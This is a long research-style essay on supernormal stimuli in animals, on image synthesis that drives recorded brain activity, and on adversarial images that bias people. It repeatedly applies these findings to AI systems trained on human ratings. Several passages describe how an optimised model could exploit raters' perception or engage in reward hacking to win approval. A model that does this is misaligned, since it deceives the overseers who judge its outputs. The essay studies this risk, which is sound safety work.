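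Exaggeration also had limits. Ross-Smith tested rods from 1 to 12 millimetres thick on 54 chicks. Pecks rose from 13.3 for the thinnest rod to 18.6 at 3 and 4.5 millimetres, then fell to 15.7 for the thickest. Hailman tested another species in *Pecking of Laughing Gull Chicks* and found that an extremely long, thin bill apparently had no advantage over the standard model. However, a stimulus can be more effective than the natural one without being much exaggerated. *The Pecking Response of Young Arctic Terns Sterna macrura* reports that chicks pecked more at a red bill with a black tip, which adults have in winter, than at the plain red bill their parents have in the breeding season.

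The chicks may have taken the rod for food rather than a parent. In a 1981 study that Ross-Smith discusses, gull chicks called to models resembling a parent's head but were fairly quiet in front of rods, even while pecking them vigorously. The researchers concluded that the chicks saw the rods as food. Ross-Smith's own chicks tended to choose food that was red, thin or striped, which fits this explanation, though the preference could also be an accident of how their nervous systems work. Researchers can't tell these possibilities apart by counting pecks, just as they can't tell from a high rating what the rater believed they saw.

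### The dispute over Tinbergen's data

When Tinbergen moved from Leiden to Oxford, he left behind data sheets and models from his early gull experiments. The biologist Carel ten Cate later compared this material with what Tinbergen had published. According to Machteld (2013), a former student of ten Cate, ten Cate found discrepancies and thought for some time before publishing them. In his essay, ten Cate traces how Tinbergen's descriptions of the experiment and its outcome moved further from the original data over the years.

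The main problem is that textbooks cite the experiment as showing that chicks prefer a red spot, but in the original data they pecked more at a model with a black one. Tinbergen later attributed this to having presented the red-spotted model more often than any other, and he adjusted the figures. His later accounts described an experiment he never carried out, in which every model appeared equally often.

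ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues (2009), in *Tinbergen revisited*, ran both versions using replicas of the original models. When they showed the red-spotted model more often than the others, red did not come first. When they showed all the models equally often, it did, while the other models kept the same order. The chicks had lost interest in the model they saw most. Tinbergen's explanation was therefore right, but he had presented a correction as if it were an observation.

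The dispute does not affect the striped rod, for which Ross-Smith's tests are better evidence than the original work. But it does show that the number of presentations can change which stimulus draws the strongest response. If people tire of a repeated feature in the same way, an exaggerated style could lose some of its appeal as training makes it common. Habituation would then partly protect raters who see many similar outputs, but not a person who sees only one.

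### Oversized eggs and beer bottles

Many ground-nesting birds roll an egg back when it lies just outside the nest. Gerard Baerends, a student of Tinbergen's, used this habit to find out how gulls recognise eggs. The University of Groningen's *Baerends' eggs* describes about 200 dummy eggs that he decorated or made in unusual shapes and took to a colony on the Dutch island of Terschelling. The gulls paid little attention to colour or spots. They ignored flat dummies and had little interest in square ones, but they made great efforts to retrieve large dummies with rounded corners.

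The university's account gives no counts, so it supports the preference for size but doesn't show how strong that preference was. The important features also differ between species. Small songbirds that lay pale blue eggs with grey dapples preferred to sit on a bright blue dummy with black dots, even though it was so large that they kept sliding off.

A stimulus can also prompt conflicting responses. Tinbergen gave herring gulls a wooden egg that was normal in shape but intensely red. The birds repeatedly began to settle on it, then pecked at it, because the shape prompted sitting and the colour prompted attack. Once a gull sat down, it could feel the egg but no longer see the red, and it came to rest. Similarly, an overseer who checks an output carefully and then approves it from a summary screen might no longer see the information they needed to reject it.

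The best-known accidental case of an exaggerated stimulus comes from Dongara in Western Australia, where the entomologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz noticed in 1981 that male jewel beetles were trying to mate with discarded beer bottles. Australian Geographic's *Australia's beer-loving jewel beetle* says the males fly one or two metres above the ground in search of females, which are large, golden-brown and flightless. The bottles were also brown and shiny, with small bumps in the glass, and were much bigger than any female. The males ignored bottles of other shades.

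Gwynne and Rentz then placed four bottles on open ground. KUNC's *The Love That Dared Not Speak Its Name* (2013) quotes their report that two of the bottles attracted beetles within 30 minutes and that six males mounted the bottles in total. No beetle left its bottle until the researchers removed it, and one stayed on while ants bit its genitals.

The observation was brief and involved few insects, and the researchers did not offer the males a bottle and a female together. It therefore shows a persistent and harmful mistake, but the claim that the beetles prefer bottles to females is an inference. The species is also uncertain. Bellamy and Weir later separated two species that earlier authors had treated as one, and National Geographic's *Jewel beetle's misplaced affection has deadly consequences* describes the identity of the beetle Gwynne and Rentz studied as still under debate. The case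 is a natural parallel to selection during training because nobody designed the bottles to attract beetles.

### Peak shift

The gulls' preferences were largely innate, but animals can also learn to prefer an exaggerated stimulus. Suppose an animal receives food for responding to one stimulus but not to a similar one. Afterwards, it often responds most strongly to a new stimulus that differs from the unrewarded one in the same direction as the rewarded one does, but by more. Psychologists call this peak shift.

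In a 1959 experiment, Hanson rewarded pigeons for pecking a key when it was lit at 550 nanometres, a yellowish green, but not when the wavelength was slightly longer. When Hanson later tested them on a range of colours, they pecked most at around 540 nanometres, where they had never received a reward.

The traditional explanation is that training creates a tendency to respond, strongest at the rewarded wavelength, and a tendency to hold back, strongest at the unrewarded one. Each spreads to nearby wavelengths, and the animal's response is the difference between them. Let the first be a bell curve of height 1 centred on 550 nanometres and the second a bell curve of height 0.8 centred on 560, both with a standard deviation of 10. The net response at wavelength x is then

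response = e^(−(x − 550)²/200) − 0.8 × e^(−(x − 560)²/200)

At 550 nanometres this gives 1 − 0.49 = 0.51. At 545.5 the tendency to respond has fallen to 0.90, but the tendency to hold back has fallen further, to 0.28, so the net response peaks at 0.62. It drops again to 0.50 at 540 and 0.13 at 530, so the animal prefers a moderate exaggeration to the most extreme stimulus available.

The peak shifts further when the two training stimuli are more similar. If the unrewarded wavelength were 580 nm instead of 560 nm, the peak in this example would move by only a quarter of a nanometre. A person who learns to tell good outputs from near misses might therefore be more prone to peak shift than one who learns from obviously bad examples. This prediction comes from the model, not from studies of raters.

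Subtraction explains the direction of the shift better than it explains the strength of the response. It predicts that training with an unrewarded colour will reduce responding to every colour, with the maximum falling from 1 to 0.62 in the example. But Hanson's pigeons pecked more at their new peak than pigeons trained only on 550 nanometres pecked at theirs.

Researchers disagree about whether peak shift and supernormal stimuli are the same thing. Stefano Ghirlanda and Magnus Enquist argued in 2003 that they essentially are, because in both cases an animal extends a response from familiar stimuli to new ones. Ross-Smith prefers to see them as two ends of a continuum from innate to learned preferences. A common mechanism, if there is one, matters here because human raters have both innate and learned preferences.

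### Why simple networks also prefer exaggeration

Enquist and Anthony Arak explored this mechanism with small artificial neural networks in the early 1990s. They trained the networks to respond to one kind of signal and not to others, but the networks responded even more strongly to some signals outside the training set. Arak and Enquist called these tendencies hidden preferences because they have no visible effect until a suitable stimulus appears. In simulations where the signals could also evolve, these preferences caused the signals to become exaggerated, although exaggeration had no other benefit.

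A single artificial neuron is enough to show why. Suppose that it must respond to males of its own species, with tails 4 centimetres long, and not to another species with tails of 2 centimetres. It could do so by calculating

total = 2 × (tail length − 3)

and converting the total into a probability of responding, as the reward model does with the difference between two scores. The probability is 12% for the 2-centimetre tail and 88% for the 4-centimetre one. For a 6-centimetre tail, which never occurred in training, it is 99.8%. Training penalised responses to short tails and rewarded responses to long ones, but it gave no information about where "long" should end.

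Adversarial examples arise in a similar way. Training determines a network's outputs on the training data, but its outputs on other inputs depend on how it happens to extrapolate. An optimiser can then raise the response by repeatedly changing the input in whichever direction increases it, which means lengthening the tail for the single neuron or adjusting thousands of pixels at once for an image classifier.

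Supernormal stimuli and adversarial examples differ in how much the object changes. Making a tail 50% longer is a large, visible change to a meaningful feature, whereas the change that made a classifier label a panda as a gibbon was too faint to see and meaningless to a person. Supernormal stimuli are thus better evidence for coarse exaggeration of familiar features than for invisible manipulation. Experimenters found them by trying a few dozen objects by hand, but neuroscientists have since automated the search for images that drive recorded neurons beyond their natural range.

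A preference for an exaggerated stimulus may not be an error. A female that prefers an unusually long tail may be choosing a good male, and Ross-Smith notes that such preferences can come to benefit both sides if the exaggerated feature is a sign of health. The beetle that tries to mate with a bottle has clearly made a mistake, because the bottle cannot produce offspring. Similarly, whether an exaggerated output counts as perceptual exploitation depends on the reference judgement.

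The networks show that exaggerated preferences can emerge from ordinary learning, without having evolved for a purpose, but not that they emerged this way in any particular animal. A preference could instead carry over from a different activity. In several species of fish, females prefer red males, perhaps because red also marks nutritious food.

### Supernormal stimuli for people

The best evidence in people comes from experiments that change one set of features and hold the rest constant, as the gull experiments did. The biologist Konrad Lorenz proposed that a large head, a round face and big eyes make infants look cute and prompt adults to care for them. In 2009 Glocker and colleagues altered photographs of infants to exaggerate or reduce these features, then showed the photographs to 122 students. The students rated the exaggerated faces as cuter than the unaltered ones and reported a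 stronger wish to look after those infants.

The altered face scored higher than the natural one, which meets the basic test for a supernormal stimulus. However, the experiment measured ratings and stated wishes rather than actual care, and the students could hardly be wrong about how cute a face seemed to them. It therefore shows that exaggeration can raise a human rating, but not that it makes people approve something bad.

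Evidence from art is more indirect. Costa and Corazza (2006) compared 776 painted portraits with photographs of people of the same sex and age, and found larger, rounder eyes and fuller lips in the paintings. When 42 art students drew themselves, they also enlarged their eyes and lips. Artists evidently exaggerate these features, perhaps because viewers like them or because their training taught them this convention. Later experiments have optimised human faces directly for the impressions they make.

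Experience may make people harder to fool than a newly hatched gull. Tinbergen describes an experiment with cichlid fish in which a male raised alone courted very simple models, even a silvery ball, while males raised with other fish courted only live females. Experience had made their courtship much more selective, but they still attacked crude models of rivals. Most human raters have seen many faces, hands and rooms but fewer robot grasps or synthetic voices, so they are presumably easier to fool with grasps and voices.

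Deirdre Barrett, a psychologist at Harvard Medical School, argues much more broadly in *Supernormal Stimuli* (2010) that human instincts for food, sex and territory evolved for life on the savannah 10,000 years ago and that modern products exploit them. Junk food offers more sugar, salt and fat than natural food, and television offers a concentrated supply of smiling faces, laughter and sudden action. Barrett extends the argument to video games, pornography, obesity and modern warfare.

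The claim that junk food and television are superstimuli is partly plausible, since people like sweet food and manufacturers can make it sweeter than fruit. But junk food is also cheap, convenient and heavily advertised, and television is easy to switch on after work, so their popularity alone doesn't show that exaggerated features cause it. The gull experiments isolated the striped rod's effect by presenting it for the same length of time as an ordinary head and requiring the same effort from the chick. It is also too easy to call a product a superstimulus after it becomes popular. If any popular product counts as one because people want it, the theory can't predict which products will succeed.

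The evolutionary account is also imprecise. By 10,000 years ago people lived on every continent except Antarctica, in forests, deserts and the Arctic as well as on savannahs, and some were already farming. A reviewer in *The Wall Street Journal* called the book timely but objected that Barrett did not weigh the harms of these stimuli against their often substantial benefits. Sweet food contains energy, and a television comedy may be worth watching, whereas the gull chick gets nothing from the rod. Someone who eats too many biscuits usually knows what they are, so the problem is appetite or self-control rather than perception.

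## Images designed to drive recorded brain activity

Tinbergen and his successors found exaggerated stimuli by altering models by hand and counting pecks. Neuroscientists can instead count spikes, the electrical pulses that nerve cells fire, and since 2019 they have used artificial neural networks to design the stimuli. Some of the resulting images make chosen cells in the visual system fire more than hundreds of photographs do, and so are the neural counterpart of a supernormal stimulus. But the experiments measure neural activity, and researchers rarely asked viewers what they saw.

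In monkeys and people, signals from the eyes reach the primary visual cortex (V1) at the back of the brain and then pass through a chain of areas, the ventral stream, that supports object recognition. A V1 cell responds mainly to edges and fine patterns in one small part of the view, called its receptive field. V4, about halfway along the chain, responds to textures, curved contours and shapes. The inferior temporal cortex (IT), at the end of the chain, contains patches of cells that respond much more strongly to faces than to other objects. An electrode often picks up several neighbouring cells at once, so researchers usually count recording sites rather than single cells.

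An encoding model predicts how strongly a site, or some other measure of brain activity, will respond to any given image. Researchers usually take an artificial network that has already learned to recognise objects and use the numbers it computes from an image as features, f. Regression then finds a weight, w, for each feature:

predicted response = w₁ × f₁(image) + w₂ × f₂(image) + … + constant

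Only the weights and the constant have to be fitted to brain recordings, so about a thousand images can be enough. The reward model in human feedback training is similar, but it predicts a rater's choices instead of a site's response.

### Closed-loop synthesis

Researchers use encoding models to design images in a procedure called closed-loop synthesis, which has five steps:

1. Show an animal many natural images and record how each site responds. In the experiments behind *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, for example, mice viewed 5,100 photographs while a microscope recorded the activity of thousands of V1 cells.
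2. Fit an encoding model to the recordings and test it on images that the fit did not use.
3. Choose a target, such as the strongest possible response from one site. Starting from random noise or a photograph, calculate how a change to each pixel would alter the predicted response, change all the pixels slightly in the helpful direction, and repeat, often thousands of times.
4. Show the finished images to the same animal, usually on the next day.
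5. Record the responses and compare them with the predictions and with the responses to natural images.

The third step uses the same kind of calculation as an attack on a classifier, but it aims for a high predicted response instead of a wrong label. It needs no animal, so a computer can test far more changes overnight than a monkey could ever look at. But the optimiser can exploit mistakes in the encoding model, producing an image that has a high predicted response but doesn't activate the brain, and only the fifth step reveals this.

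*Neural population control via deep image synthesis* (Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo, 2019) applied the procedure to V4 in macaque monkeys and pushed the firing of targeted sites beyond naturally occurring levels. *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) describes the two tests used in the 2019 study. The first was to drive one site as hard as possible, and the second was to drive one site while keeping the other recorded sites quiet. In both tests, the synthetic images came closer to the goal than hundreds of naturalistic images.

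The second test is harder because a bright, busy picture might excite every site in V4. Control worked even for sites with overlapping receptive fields, so it must have relied on differences in what the sites respond to, and not only on which part of the visual field each one covers. Bashivan and colleagues called the method "not yet perfect" and expected more accurate models to bring more accurate control.

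Experiments on mice in the same year applied the loop to V1 and made a stricter comparison with natural images. For each of 150 cells in one mouse, the researchers searched 5,000 new photographs for the one expected to excite the cell most, after cropping and adjusting them to match the optimised image in size, position and contrast. The optimised image drew the stronger response from 114 cells, and the difference was statistically clear for 52 of them. The photograph did clearly better for 11 cells. The best photographs looked very similar to the optimised images, which suggests that the patterns that most excite these cells do occur in nature. They are rare, however, as only about one photograph in 2,500 reached three quarters of the response to the optimised image.

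### Evolution without a model

In *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019) showed in awake macaques that an optimiser can also work without an encoding model. They used a generator, a network that turns a list of numbers into a picture. They started with random lists, showed the monkey the resulting pictures and recorded how strongly a cell fired in response to each. A genetic algorithm then kept the lists whose pictures made the cell fire most strongly, mixed them and added small random changes to produce the next generation of pictures.

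After enough generations, the evolved images activated the cells more than large numbers of natural images did. Each cell also tended to respond more strongly to new images that more closely resembled its evolved image, which suggests that the evolved image had features that generally activate the cell and was not an isolated exception.

The method is closer to training on human ratings than closed-loop synthesis is, because it uses only a score for each picture. Scores carry too little information to set every pixel separately, but the generator has far fewer settings than a picture has pixels. *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity* used such a generator and reports that it can draw countless combinations of contours, spots, colours and textures, many of them reminiscent of objects or parts of objects. Random changes to its settings therefore produce different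 shapes rather than the static that random changes to pixels would produce. Image generators trained on human ratings have the same advantage.

Xiao and Kreiman (2020) later tested this evolutionary method systematically in *XDream*. They used units of artificial networks because the same tests on real cells would have required an impractical amount of recording.

### Shifting a chosen pattern of activity in IT

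In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) made hard-to-see changes to ordinary photographs to try to shift the activity of a group of IT sites in a direction chosen beforehand. This was a harder task than in 2019, when the images could look like anything.

The researchers ran six experiments in three macaques. On the first day of each, the monkey saw 10,000 to 11,000 photographs, twice each, while electrodes recorded from typically ten sites. Overnight, the researchers fitted an encoding model built on an adversarially trained network and used it to alter a new set of photographs, typically in 5,000 small steps per picture. On the second day, the monkey saw the original and altered versions in random order, usually 40 times each and for a tenth of a second at a time.

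The researchers measured shifts in units of σ, the standard deviation of a site's responses to about 50 natural images. The whole ordinary range of a site, from its weakest response to its strongest, spans roughly 4σ. If Δ is the list of changes in the n sites' responses and u is the intended direction, written as a list of length 1, then

intended shift = Δ · u

side effect = |Δ − (Δ · u)u| ÷ √(n − 1)

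The first formula gives the part of the change along the target direction. The second averages the rest over the other n − 1 directions.

In the simplest case, the goal was to raise activity at one site without changing it at neighbouring sites. Gaziv and colleagues report results for three targets in a group of seven sites, each tested with 50 photographs.

| Target site | Response to original photographs (spikes per second) | Average response to altered photographs | Average shift |
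|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54 to 294 | 514 | 5.4σ |
| 2 | 78 to 223 | 252 | 3.8σ |
| 3 | 27 to 164 | 152 | 3.5σ |

The first two sites fired more on average than they had for any of the original photographs. The third stayed just inside its natural range, but the alterations made it respond to an average scene almost as strongly as it normally would to the scene that drives it most. The untargeted sites mostly changed little.

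Four of the experiments used more general targets, in which several of ten sites had to rise together in set proportions. The typical intended shift was 2.7σ, about two thirds of a site's ordinary range. This was 2.5 times the side effect, which was therefore about 1.1σ. But that figure is an average over nine unintended directions, and the total unintended shift was √9 = 3 times as large, or about 3.2σ, so it was at least as large as the intended shift. The unintended shift varied between pictures and partly cancelled out over several of them, which reduced the side effect to about 0.55σ.

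The choice of targets also made the results look somewhat better. The encoding model predicted that some directions would be much easier to reach than others, and the recordings largely matched this ranking. In three of the four experiments, the researchers tested the eight directions that the model ranked easiest and the two it ranked hardest. Raising activity was also easier than lowering it, so they concentrated on increases.

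To imitate natural viewing, the researchers photographed 12 scenes with a smartphone and showed the monkey eight crops from each in quick succession, as if its eyes were moving around the scene. Activity shifted about as much as under ordinary laboratory conditions, 2.9σ compared with 3.2σ. The target this time was the Massachusetts Institute of Technology logo, cut into 11 columns, each converted into a pattern of activity across six sites. When the researchers plotted the recorded changes side by side, the logo was recognisable.

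Gaziv and colleagues had to calculate a separate change for each photograph. They also looked for a single change that would work when added to any photograph, but in the encoding model such changes generally had no net effect in the intended direction, and the team did not test one on the monkeys. This would hinder anyone trying to overlay a single pattern on a live camera feed. It matters less for an image generator, which computes every picture from scratch.

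The measured shifts were also smaller and less precise than the encoding model predicted, which was typically a shift between 2.5σ and 8σ with very small side effects. This may be because each monkey's visual system differs from the network, or because the recordings did not determine the model's weights well enough. To examine the second possibility, the researchers replaced the monkey with simulated sites taken from the network itself, which the network therefore described perfectly. Even with about as many images as ImageNet, a standard collection of over a million, the ratio of intended shift to side effect was five times lower than predicted. More recordings alone would therefore be unlikely to close the gap.

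### Why good prediction does not guarantee control

Bashivan and colleagues expected more accurate models to bring better control, but this holds only if accuracy means more than predicting responses to ordinary photographs. *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences* (Prince, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared two encoding models of face-selective sites in IT, one using a standard image classifier and the other an adversarially trained version of the same network. After being fitted to 800 natural images, the two models predicted responses to new ones about equally well.

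The researchers then used each model to alter ten photographs in 11 graded steps, from a version predicted to lower a site's response to one predicted to raise it. If a model has captured what the site responds to, the recorded responses should rise with the predictions. Across five sites, the average correlation between predicted and recorded responses was 0.86 for the adversarially trained model and 0.47 for the standard model. In a second monkey, the correlations were 0.71 and 0.31.

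In a further test, the researchers made images that one model predicted would excite a site and the other predicted would suppress it. Only the adversarially trained model's predictions correlated positively with the recordings. The researchers judged that this model's alterations emphasised the contours of whole faces, while the standard model's emphasised local textures such as hair and fur.

The fitting method doesn't seem to explain the difference. *Talk at VSS2025 Symposium Model-optimized stimuli* (2025) describes a related experiment that fitted both networks with two kinds of regression, and all the resulting models again had similar accuracy on new photographs.

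Wang, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control*, explain how a model can predict brain activity well but control it poorly. The model can predict responses to natural images as long as its weighted sum of features is accurate, even if the individual weights are wrong. Wrong weights impair control because the optimiser changes the image in proportion to them. Natural images vary a lot in some features, such as the broad layout of light and dark, and very little in others, such as the finest textures. A large error in the weight of a feature that hardly varies barely affects prediction, so fitting the model to the recordings does little to correct it.

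A small example shows the size of the effect. Suppose that a site responds to one coarse feature with a weight of 1 and ignores a fine one, whose true weight is 0. Across natural images, the coarse feature has a standard deviation of 1 and the fine one of 0.01. A researcher records responses to 1,000 images, with random noise that also has a standard deviation of 1. In ordinary regression, the typical error of a weight is

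error = noise ÷ (√number of images × standard deviation of the feature)

For the coarse feature this is 1 ÷ (31.6 × 1) = 0.03, and for the fine one it is 1 ÷ (31.6 × 0.01) = 3.2, so the fitted weights might be 1 and 3. On natural images the mistake adds an error of only 3 × 0.01 = 0.03, and the predictions correlate with the site's true responses at over 0.999.

If the optimiser moves the image a distance of 1 unit, split between the features in proportion to their weights, the coarse feature rises by 0.32 and the fine one by 0.95, which is 95 times its natural standard deviation. The model predicts a gain of 0.32 + 3 × 0.95 = 3.2, but the site's response rises by only 0.32, because nearly all of the change is in a texture that doesn't affect the site. This fits another of Wang and colleagues' observations, that models which fail at control tend to produce fine-grained patterns.

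The example also explains why some models whose own optimised images fail to drive neurons can still pick out the effective images among those made with other models. The faulty model correctly predicts that an image that raises only the coarse feature by 1 unit will raise the site's response by 1. Its error appears only when an image contains far more fine texture than natural images do, as its own optimised images do.

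The same defect could arise in a reward model fitted to raters' choices, which might predict new choices well yet lead an optimiser towards features that raters don't care about. This would be reward hacking rather than perceptual exploitation. An inaccurate model of the viewer offers the viewer some protection, because the optimiser wastes changes on features they ignore. This protection weakens as models come to resemble human vision more closely, and Prince and colleagues' results suggest that adversarial training already moves them in that direction.

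### Tests on people and on simulated brains

Researchers rarely have electrodes in a human brain, so most experiments on people use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). It measures blood flow, which rises with neural activity, in small blocks of tissue called voxels. Each voxel contains very many cells, and each measurement takes seconds, so control is much coarser than in monkeys.

Margaret Henderson and colleagues describe one such test in the Vision Sciences Society's *Functional Organization of Visual Pathways 2* (2026), a set of conference abstracts. Their method, BrainDiVE, uses an fMRI encoding model to guide an image generator towards pictures that should activate a chosen brain region. They scanned 12 people who had not contributed to the original model. The synthesised images activated the intended regions and could activate one of two face-selective regions more than the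 other. Measures of category selectivity were higher than with natural images. Selectivity compares a region's responses to different kinds of picture, so a higher value doesn't by itself mean that any synthesised image activated the region more strongly than the best photograph would have.

Shinkle and Lescroart (2025), in *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*, fitted the weights of an encoding model to fMRI responses to film clips. They then made images without an image generator, starting from random noise and adjusting it over 2,500 rounds to raise the predicted response of a single voxel or a whole region. Eyes and mouths appeared in the images for face regions, and buildings and streets appeared in those for scene regions.

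Two people then viewed images made for five regions while in the scanner. Four of the regions responded most to the images made for them, but the difference was statistically significant in three regions for one person and in only one for the other. A second round used images designed from the average predictions for four people and shown to four others. Three regions responded significantly more to the images made for them. Both rounds compared these images only with images made for other regions, so the results show that the method can target a region but don't show whether its images drive a stronger response than natural pictures.

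Chen, Jamison and colleagues (2025) made a more demanding comparison in *NeuroVolve*, which targeted the amygdala, a structure deep in the brain involved in emotion. They began with 65 photographs for which encoding models predicted an amygdala response near zero, and altered them to raise the prediction in one set and lower it in another. They also picked the 65 photographs with the highest predicted response and the 65 with the lowest from a pool of 72,000. Six new participants saw all five sets in the scanner.

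The images designed to raise the response produced a stronger response than the neutral photographs they started from, but no stronger than the best natural photographs. The images designed to lower the response had no statistically clear effect. The successful images mostly showed faces with strong expressions, such as smiles and open mouths, which ordinary photographs could also supply and people could recognise without a brain model.

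The comparisons with natural images suggest that the advantage of synthetic images shrinks as the number of natural images grows. In monkeys, synthetic images beat hundreds of natural ones. In the mouse, they beat the best of 5,000 for most cells but not all, and in the human amygdala they only equalled the best of 72,000. The species, brain areas and measurements all differ, so this is only a pattern worth testing. If it holds, selecting the best of very many ordinary outputs could drive a response about as far as deliberate synthesis. Training on human ratings already involves a lot of selection.

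Results from real and simulated brains are easiest to confuse in *MindPilot* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026). Its system uses electroencephalography (EEG), which records faint voltages on the scalp. A feature extractor turns the signal into a list of numbers, the system compares the list with a target, and an image generator uses the resulting score to make the next pictures. In most of the experiments, the signal came from a network that predicts EEG, not from a real brain. In those experiments, the similarity score rose from an average of 0.60 for random pictures to 0.85 for the best step, which shows that the search can work when an artificial network supplies the response.

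Ten people took part in the real-time version. Each memorised a picture, then viewed generated pictures while their EEG guided the search, and rated how similar each one was to the memorised picture. The ratings rose over ten steps, and the EEG-based scores correlated with them. The correlation analysis covers only six people because the researchers excluded four for poor recordings. They documented no numerical threshold for what counted as poor. The real experiment therefore supports EEG-guided search, but much less firmly than the simulated results might suggest.

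The same participants also did an emotional task, in which they rated pictures from sad (0) to happy (1) and the system tried to raise the ratings. Average ratings rose from 0.45 to 0.60. The feedback came from the ratings, not the EEG, so this result is not evidence of neural control. It shows that a generator can raise a human rating within ten rounds, but if the later pictures showed happier things, the higher ratings were accurate.

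*NEvo* (Tang, Salehi and colleagues, 2026) optimises video, but has so far reported only simulated results. The system evolves text prompts for a video generator, which produces two-second clips, and a model that predicts fMRI responses scores each clip. Clips optimised for a face region contained faces, those for a motion region contained coherent movement, and those for a region that processes social interaction contained social interaction. The predicted response to a moving clip exceeded that to its first frame held still by 0.61 units in the motion region and 0.14 in the face region. When the search had to start from a picture of two discs of modelling clay, clips optimised for the social region gave the discs face-like features and made them interact.

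No participant watched any of these clips. The same encoding model guided the search and scored the results, so a clip that exploited the model's errors would have scored highly. Chen and colleagues partly avoided this problem by scoring their images with a second model before testing them in the scanner, though both models were trained on recordings from the same people. Work presented in the same Vision Sciences Society session gives specific reasons for caution with artificial video. Ruolin Wang and colleagues tested 126 encoding models of regions selective for faces, places and bodies. The models did not predict responses to synthetic images or to moving video, and even the most predictive models often failed to reproduce established experimental findings.

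### When a change in neural activity changes what people report

A change in IT activity need not change what anyone sees. Gaziv and colleagues judged by eye that their changes to the images were nearly imperceptible, although these changes shifted activity by most of a site's ordinary range. They suggest that many different states of IT may correspond to much the same percept. They recorded about ten sites at a time from a region of perhaps 10 million neurons, and the monkeys only had to keep their eyes on a dot, so the experiment could not show an effect on behaviour.

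Activity in these areas does influence behaviour under other conditions. Electrical stimulation of monkeys' visual cortex can shift their choices in the direction a model predicted in advance, though by a smaller amount. But an electrode bypasses the eyes and can create brain states that no picture would produce.

Yuan and colleagues tested neurons and people on the same pictures. They altered photographs of human faces to look like monkey faces, monkey faces to look human, and random noise to look like faces. They limited the average squared change per pixel, on a brightness scale from 0 to 255, and tested ten limits from 200 to 800. The highest limit corresponds to a typical change of 28 brightness steps, which is about 11% of the full range and plainly visible. Replacing a human face with the most similar of 250 monkey faces requires an average squared change of about 2,800.

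The study compared four ways of altering a picture within the budget. The simplest blended the picture with the most similar one from the other category. Another used CycleGAN, a network that learns to translate one kind of picture into another. A third altered the picture to fool a group of 14 image classifiers. The last used an encoding model fitted to only 22 face-selective cells in one monkey, and altered the picture until the predicted responses matched the average pattern for the target category.

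Two monkeys viewed the pictures while electrodes recorded activity in their face patches. The researchers trained software to tell human from monkey faces by this activity, and counted an altered picture as a success if the software assigned it to the target category. The monkeys themselves did not report what they saw. Online participants judged the pictures by pressing a key. They saw each picture for at least a second, longer than the brief flashes used in earlier experiments, and the analysis included only those who sorted unaltered pictures with over 95% accuracy.

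| Intended change | Monkey neurons, most successful method | People, most successful method | People, most successful control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human face to monkey face | 21% | 64% | 14% |
| Monkey face to human face | 69% | 77% | 31% |
| Noise to face | 91% | 94% | 18% |

The percentages are for the highest budget. The controls included blurring and other general damage of the same size, and the targeted changes turned upside down, so people were not just guessing at spoiled pictures. The second row means little for monkey neurons, because general damage also made the software classify many monkey faces as human.

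The first row is the most informative about optimisation. The encoding model worked best on people there, misleading them on 64% of pictures, significantly more than blending did. A model of 22 cells in one monkey helped to change what people reported, so the recorded brain need not be the viewer's own. For the other two kinds of change, plain blending, which needs no brain model, worked best, with or without first aligning the two pictures.

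Success with neurons did not reliably predict success with people. The encoding-model images that misled people 64% of the time made the recorded cells respond as if to monkey faces only 19% of the time. CycleGAN images had the highest neural success rate, at 21%, but were much less effective with people. When the CycleGAN changes were turned upside down, they still succeeded with 16% of pictures in the neural test, although people did not take them for monkey faces. Across individual pictures, success with neurons and success with people were positively correlated, about as strongly as the consistency of the measurements allowed. The recorded cells therefore carry some of the information that people use, but optimising for those cells alone would often lead to the wrong choice of picture for misleading people.

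The attack on the 14 classifiers barely affected monkeys or people, even at the highest budget. The classifiers gave the wrong species half the time at a budget of 2 to 4, less than a hundredth of what was needed to make people err as often. Yuan and colleagues caution that this comparison exaggerates the difference, because they could optimise directly against the classifiers but only indirectly against people.

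It is debatable whether the participants made a mistake. The reference judgement is the category of the original photograph, but at the highest budget the picture has visible monkey features, so someone who calls it a monkey may be describing it fairly. In the noise condition, blending puts a real face into the picture, so calling it a face is correct. The human-to-monkey result is the best candidate for an error because, for the same amount of change to the picture, the encoding model changed more answers than blending with a real monkey face did. Even so, the participants had only two answers to choose from and could not say that the picture looked like an altered human.

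Ratings are a further step removed from neural activity. A face cell firing at twice its usual rate signals something about faces, not whether the picture is good, and none of these experiments traced how such a cell's activity affects a decision to approve. Developers also don't have recordings from their raters' brains. They could use encoding models from other people, as the fMRI experiments did, but ratings are a more direct target and developers already collect them. Ratings do arrive more slowly than neural recordings. One of Gaziv and colleagues' monkeys provided responses to over 20,000 picture presentations in a session, whereas the simulated backflip used about 900 human comparisons.

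The neural experiments also had no good and bad outputs for viewers to judge, so they don't provide a false approval rate. An experimenter could measure one by showing people pictures of real and faked robot grasps, altering the fakes to produce the IT activity that a real grasp evokes, and counting how many more fakes people approve when they are altered than when they are not.

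## Small image changes that bias human classification

Yuan and colleagues altered pictures of faces to fool 14 image classifiers, but people who saw the altered pictures barely reacted. Researchers at Google found in two studies that attacks of this kind influence people, though so weakly that only a sensitive test can detect the effect. In both studies, they optimised changes to photographs against artificial networks, without brain recordings or human ratings, and then measured how often the changes pushed people's answers in the direction the networks predicted.

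### Brief exposures

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, optimised each image change against ten networks at once. A change that misleads many networks is more likely to transfer to another one, and they hoped it would also transfer to people. They also put a simulated retina in front of each network. It blurred the image more towards the edges, as the eye does when it looks at the centre, so fine detail in the corners, which a person would not see, did not help to mislead the networks.

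The photographs came in three groups: cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, and broccoli and cabbages. The optimiser looked for changes that would make the networks classify a picture as the other member of its group, such as a cat as a dog. It could change each pixel by up to 32 of the 255 brightness levels, about an eighth of the full range. Changes of this size are visible, but the researchers judged them too small to alter what someone with time to look would see in the picture. They kept only pictures that misled all ten networks.

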